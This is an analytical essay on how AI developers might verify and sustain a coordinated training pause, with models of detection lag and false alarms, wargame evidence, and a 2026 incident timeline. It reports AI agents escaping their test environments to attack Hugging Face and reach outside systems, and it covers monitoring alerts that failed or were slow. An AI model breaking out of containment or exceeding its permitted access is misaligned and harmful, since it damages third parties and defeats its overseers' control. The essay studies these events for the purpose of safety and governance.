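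The slower check may still be fast enough. If the test takes one day, the inspection five and the decision three, the total lag is nine days, which is within the 13-day limit, although a real cheater could keep training throughout. A 30-day inspection would be too slow if a cheater could win outright, but acceptable under the 81-day limit. Fast detection is valuable mainly because it leaves more time to check whether a possible violation is real.

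Suppose developer A is keeping to the pause and uses its data centre one weekend to run a finished model on a huge batch of documents. On Monday, the meter raises a false alarm. Developer B resumes training on Tuesday to avoid falling behind. On Wednesday, A's own monitoring correctly reports that B is training, so A resumes as well. By Thursday, each has sound evidence that the other is training, and B's mistake is hard to undo. If B had waited until Saturday for an inspector's report, it would have learned about the documents and the pause would have survived.

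People in the experiment usually recovered from a breach, but they could see at once when a partner resumed cooperating. Developer A never stopped cooperating, so it has no breach to reverse and no equally clear way to reassure B. B could reduce the danger by choosing a response it can undo, such as preparing its computers for training without starting a run.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because they make the pause worth less. If they end the pause at a yearly rate *f*, and nobody can win outright, the condition becomes

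e^(−(*r* + *f*)*L*) ≥ (*x* − 10)/(*x* − *y*)

False alarms that end the pause have the same effect as greater impatience. One such alarm a year would cut the longest tolerable detection lag from 81 days to about 41. A verifier that halves the lag but causes many more false alarms could leave the pause weaker than before.

As compliance with a pause improves, any given alarm becomes more likely to be false. If one site in 100 is secretly training and using the best disguise, an alarm from the day-long test would be right about 85% of the time, given the simulated error rates. If only one site in 1,000 is doing so, the figure would fall to about 37%. Harmless activity that looks like training would lower both figures.

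A reader's comment on *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, another LessWrong post, suggests that cheaters might stay within the normal level of false alarms and let the verifier learn to ignore them, rather than try to evade detection. A slow follow-up check protects against this too, but only if inspectors carry it out. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site in a member country, but that no country has ever done so.

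A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argues that each improvement in monitoring may also expose valuable secrets. If the parties limit what inspectors can see, some doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspections. An AI tool that interprets monitoring data better could detect more violations, but it could also reveal more of what a developer wanted to keep private.

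### The airlines' version

Friedman and Oprea begin their paper with a case in which quick monitoring helped companies and hurt their customers. In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a shared computer system, ATPCO, that let them change fares rapidly and see their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for the airlines to keep prices high, which cost customers up to $2 billion.

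To see how this works, suppose two airlines each sell 100 tickets a week on a route at $300. One cuts its fare to $270 and sells 120 tickets, so it takes in an extra $2,400 a week until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 100 tickets at $270 and takes in $3,000 a week less than before. If the rival needs a month to respond, the first airline gains a little over $10,000 before the loss begins. If the rival responds within an hour, the gain is about $14, so neither airline has much reason to cut its fare. (The numbers are invented, and assume that the planes have empty seats and extra passengers cost nothing to carry.)

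AI developers that could monitor each other this closely might use the information to keep a pause, but they could also use it to keep prices high or avoid competing on safety. A verifier that told each developer only whether its rivals were training would be less useful for keeping prices high than one that shared everything it saw.

The condition for a stable pause has the same limitation. If a developer expects to get at least as much from mutual racing as from mutual restraint, *y* is 10 or more and the right-hand side is at least 1, so no lag above zero can satisfy the condition. Faster detection can therefore help developers keep a pause only if they already prefer it to an open race.

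## Have AI developers slowed down when they saw danger?

By the end of November 2026, the heads of several AI companies had said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each interrupted or delayed some of their training. But the companies hadn't agreed to pause together, so the closest thing to experience of a joint slowdown comes from games about one.

### Forty-three races around a table

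Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe a game called Intelligence Rising, in which players act out a race to build advanced AI. Two teams play governments and two play multinational technology companies. A turn works like this:

1. Each team divides its research effort among technologies on a "tree", where some discoveries depend on earlier ones.
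2. Each team also chooses up to two policy actions. These are open-ended, so players can propose a treaty if they want one.
3. The teams commit themselves without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out all the results at once, partly from each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

The evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators, who looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that international agreements and challenges to how well they held were recurring themes.

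The facilitators consider international cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe, but stress how hard it is to align the interests of companies with those of governments. An agreement among four teams is also fragile. If each team had an 80% chance of keeping the agreement in any one turn, it would survive one turn 41% of the time and three turns only 7% of the time. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game, which may be the most useful hint about when real developers would reconsider.

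The game's format probably makes cooperation look harder than it needs to be. A team that breaks an agreement gets at least a full turn before anyone can respond, as in the slower versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The designers also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the same facilitators judged the results and later drew the lessons. But players give up no real revenue when they slow down, which should make cooperation easier.

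### Nine days to recognise its own agents

The real crisis came in July 2026, when AI agents got out of the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, dates the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On 16 July the company announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were.

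OpenAI didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack's effects. On 19 July OpenAI found an attack on its own store of software packages, linked it to the hacking tests and started cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

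Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know where it came from, and OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agents had done. A tool that read OpenAI's records faster might have saved a few days. A tool that compared those records with outside news might have linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face made its announcement.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that's right, OpenAI already had suitable monitoring tools but wasn't using them in the right place. But it's easier to show that a filter would have caught a known attack than to show that it would have done so without giving staff too many false alarms to handle.

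Working out exactly what had happened took longer than stopping the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face's account changed. The announcement on 16 July mentioned access to limited internal datasets and credentials. A reconstruction on 27 July added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content, and later edits corrected the length of the attack. On 30 July Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about third parties, because the maintainers of one hacking benchmark had played no part in OpenAI's test. A fast sensemaking tool given only the first announcement would have summarised an incomplete account.

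OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July and later brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the groups' 91-page analysis and OpenAI's own 37-page report came out on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis covers how the agents carried out the attack but not the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise it.

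### Agreement in principle

Many people in the industry already wanted some way to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone and lacked the tools to do it together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools but didn't ask anyone to pause yet.

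The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters because a developer may be willing to pause only if it expects its rivals to pause too, and a public list of names is better evidence that they will than private conversations are. However, the letter did not commit its signatories to any action.

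Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says his position had hardened because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. He thought that within six to 12 months such agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers even an extra year or two for safety work.

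He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, except that it could remove sensitive information. This would let outsiders see what Anthropic was doing but would not require it to slow down.

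Amodei said an agreement between companies would need an exemption from US antitrust law. He is right, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can also keep prices high, as the airlines showed.

The other companies responded quickly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that progress needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

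The governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that a coordinated slowdown wasn't going to happen.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

OpenAI has slowed down on its own at least twice. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

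InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates that incident to 20 September, and OpenAI had announced the wider pause by 25 September. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to earlier incidents, in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer.

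These pauses are the clearest evidence that a leading developer will slow down after seeing danger, even when its rivals haven't promised to follow. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But the danger in these cases was easy to attribute, because OpenAI's own agents had misbehaved on its own systems, and in July another company had made the attack public. A forecast that a future model might be dangerous would have been much easier to dismiss.

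### Six weeks, announced twice

Amodei says Anthropic's delay, by contrast, didn't follow an incident. On 30 November he announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values), and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

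Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, it would lose almost half of that lead. If it was behind, the delay might put it out of the race for months, or might have very little effect if everyone ahead of it was slowing down too.

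Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to investors. For five weeks, a rival willing to slow down if Anthropic did might have missed the news unless it had read the risk factors.

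Tech Trenches also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. The power meters that could detect a large training run could show that no run was under way in December, but not that the company had ever planned one.

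Anthropic adopted another rule that is hard for outsiders to check. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to help make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Anthropic currently decides which research counts as safety work.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers. To see how this could limit self-improving AI, suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new generation, and AI later cuts this to 30. Without a wait, the pace would rise from about three generations a year to 12. With a wait of 75 days between generations, it would rise only from about two to about three and a half. Even if building a model took no time, the wait would limit the company to about five generations a year. The effect would be smaller if the company could keep making progress with its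 previous model during the wait.

### A common measure

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind.

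Such limits need a measure of capability that all developers accept. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text contains *N* tokens and the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

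Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so the natural logarithms of the token probabilities add up to −150 for both. If one developer divides the page into 100 tokens, its model has a perplexity of about 4.5. If the other divides it into 150, its model has a perplexity of about 2.7 and looks much better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per word or per character, but they would also have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

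Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed shared measures on 22 November. He acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. A shared measure would also show developers how close they are to each other, which can tighten a highly decisive race.

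Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan gives more of these jobs to the state. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release, though neither plan would stop AI development.

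### Who gains when everyone slows down?

Critics have long suspected that safety proposals serve the companies that make them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued after the second essay that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let the leading companies keep out new competitors.

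Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay appeared, and they rose about 7% on the day it came out. Tech Trenches admits it can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

A company with a three-month lead loses about half of it by delaying six weeks alone, but keeps all of it if a law delays everyone by six weeks. Self-interest therefore explains support for such a law better than it explains a unilateral delay, unless the company would have been late anyway and presented the delay as a choice. A company might also support a law because it is tired of being slowed by precautions its rivals don't take, which is the reason OpenAI gives. Since either motive would lead a company to support the same law, we can't tell from its support which one it has.

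A waiting period that covered only models that advance the frontier would mainly delay the leader, which counts a little against the charge. Much would depend on how the law defined the frontier and how much small companies had to spend to prove that they were well behind it.

Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. By the end of that month, though, it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. A company can release a finished model while delaying the next one, so these releases don't prove the pauses were fake. But a rival that judged the pace of the race by product launches would have seen no reason to slow down.

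### If only the United States slowed

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, has tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose in a more limited slowdown. Its estimate depends on how much Chinese developers rely on following American ones.

They can save time and money by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), buying datasets once these become cheaper, copying proven techniques or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Its estimate has three parts:

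- Chinese models come out about seven months after comparable American ones, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while.
- The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. IFP, the US think tank, estimates that this should put them about 13 months ahead.
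- IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months or so to distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader is worth somewhat more than this, because distillation is only one way to do it.

If American developers gave up half of their computing power, they would lose one of the four doublings that make up the factor of 16. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, this would reduce the 13 months by about 3.3, to about 9.8. The American lead would then fall from 6.5 months to 4.9 if Chinese developers still made up half the gap by following, or to 3.3 if they still made up the full 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it looks reasonable for a cut of this size. A cut of three quarters would leave a lead of 3.3 months if Chinese developers made up half the gap, and no lead if they made up the full 6.5 months.

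ChinaTalk also considers longer delays before release, with no limits on development. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. This would work only if the models stayed secret. A delay would also do little about dangers that arise before release, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

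It isn't clear how much Chinese developers can still learn by distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Developers can also watch the steps an American model takes when it writes code, even if its reasoning is hidden. If the safeguards work, China will fall further behind anyway, and the United States can slow down with less risk of losing its lead. If they fail, Chinese developers will go on gaining from each new American release, so they will lose more if American developers hold releases back.

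These estimates make a temporary American slowdown look less risky than many people assume. They are much less informative about a long slowdown, since any fixed lead eventually runs out if only one side stops.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | Hugging Face announces it (16 July) | 5 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | OpenAI traces it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 |
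| Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | OpenAI announces a partial training pause (18 August) | 38 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports (26 August) | 46 |
| Agent reaches an outside chatbot (20 September) | OpenAI announces a wider pause (by 25 September) | 5 or fewer |
| Amodei calls for companies to coordinate (12 September) | Still no agreement on pace (30 November) | 79 and counting |

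Noticing and interpreting took days, and after the September incident even the response took less than a week. OpenAI may have responded faster because it had been through a similar crisis two months earlier, or because the whole industry was watching. Agreeing has taken far longer, and faster analysis of the incidents would have saved little of that time. By mid-September, the heads of the leading companies broadly accepted that there was a danger, but they still lacked an antitrust exemption, a common measure and a government that wanted a slowdown.

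Nine days is still slow for a company tracing its own agents. In the earlier calculation, if a cheater might win outright, a pause could survive a reaction lag of only about 13 days. Tracing alone would have taken most of that time. A rival trying to hide its work would presumably be harder to trace.

AI tools did help with the early steps. Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely and improve its alerts. These are all fast tools. There is no public sign that any of these companies paused because of an AI forecast or pre-mortem, or that an AI tool helped them negotiate with each other.

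Verification may be slower still, even between companies that say they want it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the companies' promise to give outside evaluators full, employee-like access, but reports that evaluators haven't received that level of access because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. A better tool for analysing a rival's records can't help much until the rival agrees to share them.

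## How can the time AI saves be kept for deliberation?

Faster analysis would have done little in 2026 to help companies and governments agree to slow down, but there is still a serious argument that cautious people need fast tools. Suppose a regulator takes 60 days to assess a new model and developers produce a new generation every 120 days. The regulator finishes 60 days before the next generation appears. If AI cuts the time between generations to 30 days, two more will have appeared by the time the assessment is ready.

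Forethought argues that AI progress may become too fast for people to follow, and that automating some of the work of understanding it could help them keep pace. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) add that small changes in timing could matter a lot, because a protective tool that arrives a few months sooner may come before the danger it addresses. People can often speed up such a tool on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require broad agreement.

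This is a good reason to notice, interpret and check things faster, but not to take irreversible actions sooner. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a similar division of military work in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. Machines would watch and analyse continuously and carry out orders, while a person would set the limits and make the decisions. The proposal is conceptual, and automation bias could still lead that person to approve whatever the machine recommended.

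### Three tools for keeping up

Forethought sketches three tools, and thinks basic versions of the first two are already feasible.

**Instant forecasting** would work like a web search. A user might ask whether a rival is slowing down. The system turns this into precise questions, such as whether the rival will release a new flagship model by June. For each one, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for recent evidence and estimates a probability. It then explains the results and how the precise questions differ from what the user meant. It could also warn users when its past forecasts on a subject have been poor.

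**Automated scenario planning** starts with a situation and a proposed action. The system fills in the details and picks the main actors. Language models play those actors one step at a time, while a "game master" model decides the results of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments changed the outcome. The game master is the weak point because more runs don't correct its errors. If it wrongly gives rivals a 70% chance of matching a pause, 500 runs will reproduce that figure to within about four percentage points, so an unsupported estimate will look precise.

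**Automated open-source intelligence** analyses public information about what people and organisations are doing. It compares each news story with its database of facts and earlier inferences, then summarises the likely motives and what the story suggests about things nobody has disclosed. Such a tool could have flagged the training delay in Anthropic's October prospectus, although reporters also found it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* shows. Forethought warns that people with private information would still have a big advantage, and that these tools would give organisations more reason to be selective about what they reveal.

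Forethought also warns that all three tools could help harmful actors as much as they help society, or more. People could use them to plan ways to benefit themselves at others' expense. If more computing power keeps improving the results, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

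### Give everyone the analysis at once

A developer that thinks its rival saw a report first has a reason to skip its own checks, like the developer with a much faster rival in the earlier example. Releasing the report to both at the same time removes that reason.

Giving everyone the same analysis at once isn't enough by itself. Share traders race to act on news even when it reaches them all at the same time, which is why batch auctions also make everyone's orders take effect together. A shared analysis of AI developers would therefore work better with an agreed period, perhaps a week, in which nobody announced or released anything in response.

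The case for simultaneous release rests on this kind of reasoning, since no trial seems to have tested it with AI analyses. Simultaneous release could also backfire. If an analysis shows that two developers are evenly matched, both may hurry. An analysis that explains how a model breaks into computers may help criminals. Publishers could share the conclusion widely but the method only with people who need it to fix the problem.

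Even then, some groups could understand the same information better than others. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that whoever has the most computing power may be able to build the best tools for working out what is true, then use them to gain money or political influence and stay ahead. If a small company and a leading developer received the same report, only the developer might be able to run a thousand scenarios on it within an hour.

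### Wait longer when the action is harder to undo

A simple calculation shows how long a developer should wait before acting. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a plan contains a serious mistake, which would cost *K*. Review finds such mistakes at a rate *λ* per day, and each day of delay costs *c*. The expected cost of waiting *t* days and then acting is

*ct* + *pK*e^(−*λt*)

and, when it pays to wait at all, the cheapest wait is

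*t* = ln(*λpK*/*c*)/*λ*

The table uses a 10% chance of a mistake and a delay cost of $1 million a day. All the figures are invented.

| Cost of the mistake | Best wait, review rate 10% a day | Best wait, review rate 20% a day |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 days | 3 days |
| $1 billion | 23 days | 15 days |
| $10 billion | 46 days | 26 days |

Mistakes usually do more harm when nobody can undo them, so irreversible actions deserve longer waits. Doubling the speed of review shortens the two longer waits and halves the risk that remains when they end. The faster speed also makes review worthwhile in the top row, where it was not before. A law that fixed every wait at 60 days would not account for either effect.

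The closest existing example is OpenAI's system of reviews, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. The reviews don't impose a fixed wait, and no study seems to have compared waits of different lengths for AI decisions.

Such a system fails if it puts an action on the wrong step, for example by treating an internal test as easy to reverse because the developer can switch it off. Switching off the model doesn't undo a break-in. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, and NDTV reports that four of Anthropic's models also got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

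A company can also commit itself to a release in small steps that each look reversible, such as announcing a date, signing up customers and hiring staff to support them. By the time the final review begins, cancelling the release would be very expensive.

### Require a pre-mortem before approval

Developers have started work on safety cases, which are similar to pre-mortems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes aviation's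 standard of rigour hard to reach.

A team writing a safety case argues for the conclusion it usually wants, while a team doing a pre-mortem assumes the opposite and looks for reasons. Requiring both would make it harder to leave out an awkward fact. Experiments suggest that pre-mortems improve the risks that groups identify, but there is weaker evidence that teams then change their plans.

Making pre-mortems compulsory could weaken them. A team that needs one to get approval can have a language model write it, file it and carry on. For every serious risk, the approver could instead require either a change to the plan or a signed explanation of why none is needed. One military proposal calls for random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. Similar audits could also reveal whether anyone had understood the pre-mortem.

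### Agree when to stop

White (2026), an official at the US Army War College, makes that proposal in the college's online journal, War Room. He argues that speed is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line he calls "predict-act". A system predicts what an enemy will do and acts by itself once its confidence passes a preset threshold. Some missile defences already work this way. The commander no longer decides during the fight, so any restraint has to be in place before it starts.

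White wants commanders to require near-certainty before a system acts in an ambiguous crisis, but to accept less certainty in fast-moving defence. He also wants systems to default to a defensive or standby posture when their confidence is low. He fears a military version of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the market in minutes.

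The same logic suggests that an AI developer should need much less evidence to stop than to speed up. Suppose halting a training run costs $1 million if the alarm is false and saves a net $99 million if the danger is real. Halting is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being right. Now suppose releasing a model early would gain $1 million if a report is right and lose $99 million if it is wrong. The developer should then release early only if it is more than 99% sure that the report is right.

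An incident at OpenAI on 20 September shows why the halt should be automatic and why someone should check that it happened. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

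In guidelines later that month, OpenAI recommended an alert that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay somewhat overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, but even a much slower alert would have left time to stop the agents.

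An alert helps only if it leads to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had some warning well before the attack. If people agree on a rule in advance, they don't have to argue about each new warning while the run continues.

Such a rule is most likely to fail because of false alarms. If a tool raises one a day and each stops training for three hours, the developer loses an eighth of its training time. Staff will then want to raise the threshold, perhaps during the run when a halt is most needed. The rule should therefore specify who can change the threshold and forbid changes during a run. Saboteurs could also feed a tool false data to trigger or prevent a halt, so White wants special teams to try to fool their own side's systems.

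The developer also needs a rule for restarting training. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI added safeguards and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A sensible rule would let outsiders look for such weaknesses before training resumes.

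Automatic responses are much more dangerous when they are aimed at others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for making commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in choices before people know enough to make them well. A tool that automatically restarted a developer's training whenever it detected possible cheating by a rival could end a pause over a false alarm. Developers should automate the decision to stop their own runs, but let people decide whether to retaliate.

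### What if the other side doesn't wait?

The obvious objection to White is that a rival that hasn't promised to wait can exploit a developer that has. If the rival knows that the developer can't release anything for 90 days, it has 90 days to win customers without competing against a new release from that developer. Anthropic told investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down.

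One answer is to make the wait conditional on what rivals do. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggested that Anthropic hold back its next large models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. If Anthropic had a finished, tested model ready to release three days after a rival's, the rival's head start would be three days instead of several months.

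This works for releases because everyone can see them, but it works less well for training, which is much harder to verify from outside. It also doesn't help when the danger comes from the developer's own model. A rival's carelessness may mean the developer loses more by waiting, but it doesn't make that model any safer. So a developer could reasonably make a wait depend on its rivals to calm competition, but not to contain a model it can't yet control.

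### An alert at two in the morning

Suppose a developer's monitoring tool reports at 2 a.m. on a Monday that a model in training can break into well-protected computer systems. With all four design choices in place, the response could follow this invented schedule, whose first steps draw on OpenAI's experience.

| Time since the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | The run stops automatically and the tool calls an engineer |
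| 5 minutes | The engineer confirms that it has stopped, or stops it by hand |
| 1–6 hours | Staff secure the records against changes and check whether the model reached any outside system |
| 6–24 hours | Two teams separately test a saved copy in isolation |
| Day 2 | The leadership, safety staff and outside evaluators receive the same report at the same time |
| Day 3 | The team holds a pre-mortem on restarting the run |
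| Day 7 | Earliest restart, with no internet access |
| Day 21 | Earliest use by employees |
| Day 60 | Earliest release to customers |

Stopping gives the developer time to find out whether the alarm is real. Suppose the alarm has a 20% chance of being right, and two teams each run a test that gives the correct answer 90% of the time. If both tests find the capability, the chance rises to about 95%. If neither does, it falls to about 0.3%. If they disagree, it stays at 20%, and the developer needs another test. These figures assume that the teams' mistakes are independent, which they won't be if both teams use the same flawed test.

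By day 3, the debate is about whether to restart rather than whether to stop, so the people who want to continue have to make the case. In the pre-mortem, someone might suggest that the model learned to hide the capability after the alert, and the developer could add a test for that. The later dates are minimums, and the team should extend them if it finds a problem it can't fix.

If a rival releases a similar model on day 10, the developer could hire more reviewers and try to bring its own release forward from day 60. But the rival's release is not evidence about whether this model is safe to restart, so the conditions for restarting should stay the same.

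OpenAI faced a less sudden version of this problem in August, when it had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the company's two-week training pause to this evidence and the July attack. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, which let it keep learning about the danger without taking the biggest risk.

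Watching for such capabilities also takes computing power. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If a developer had no spare chips, a 100-day run could take 120 days, but the developer can plan for that delay.

### Four questions to ask about a tool

Before using an AI tool for an important decision, a developer or government could ask:

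1. **Which steps does it speed up?** If it speeds up choosing and acting but not checking, the user should set aside time for checking before seeing the recommendation.
2. **Who sees its output first?** If one party gets a head start, others may act on rumours. Sharing the output at a set time can help, unless the details are dangerous.
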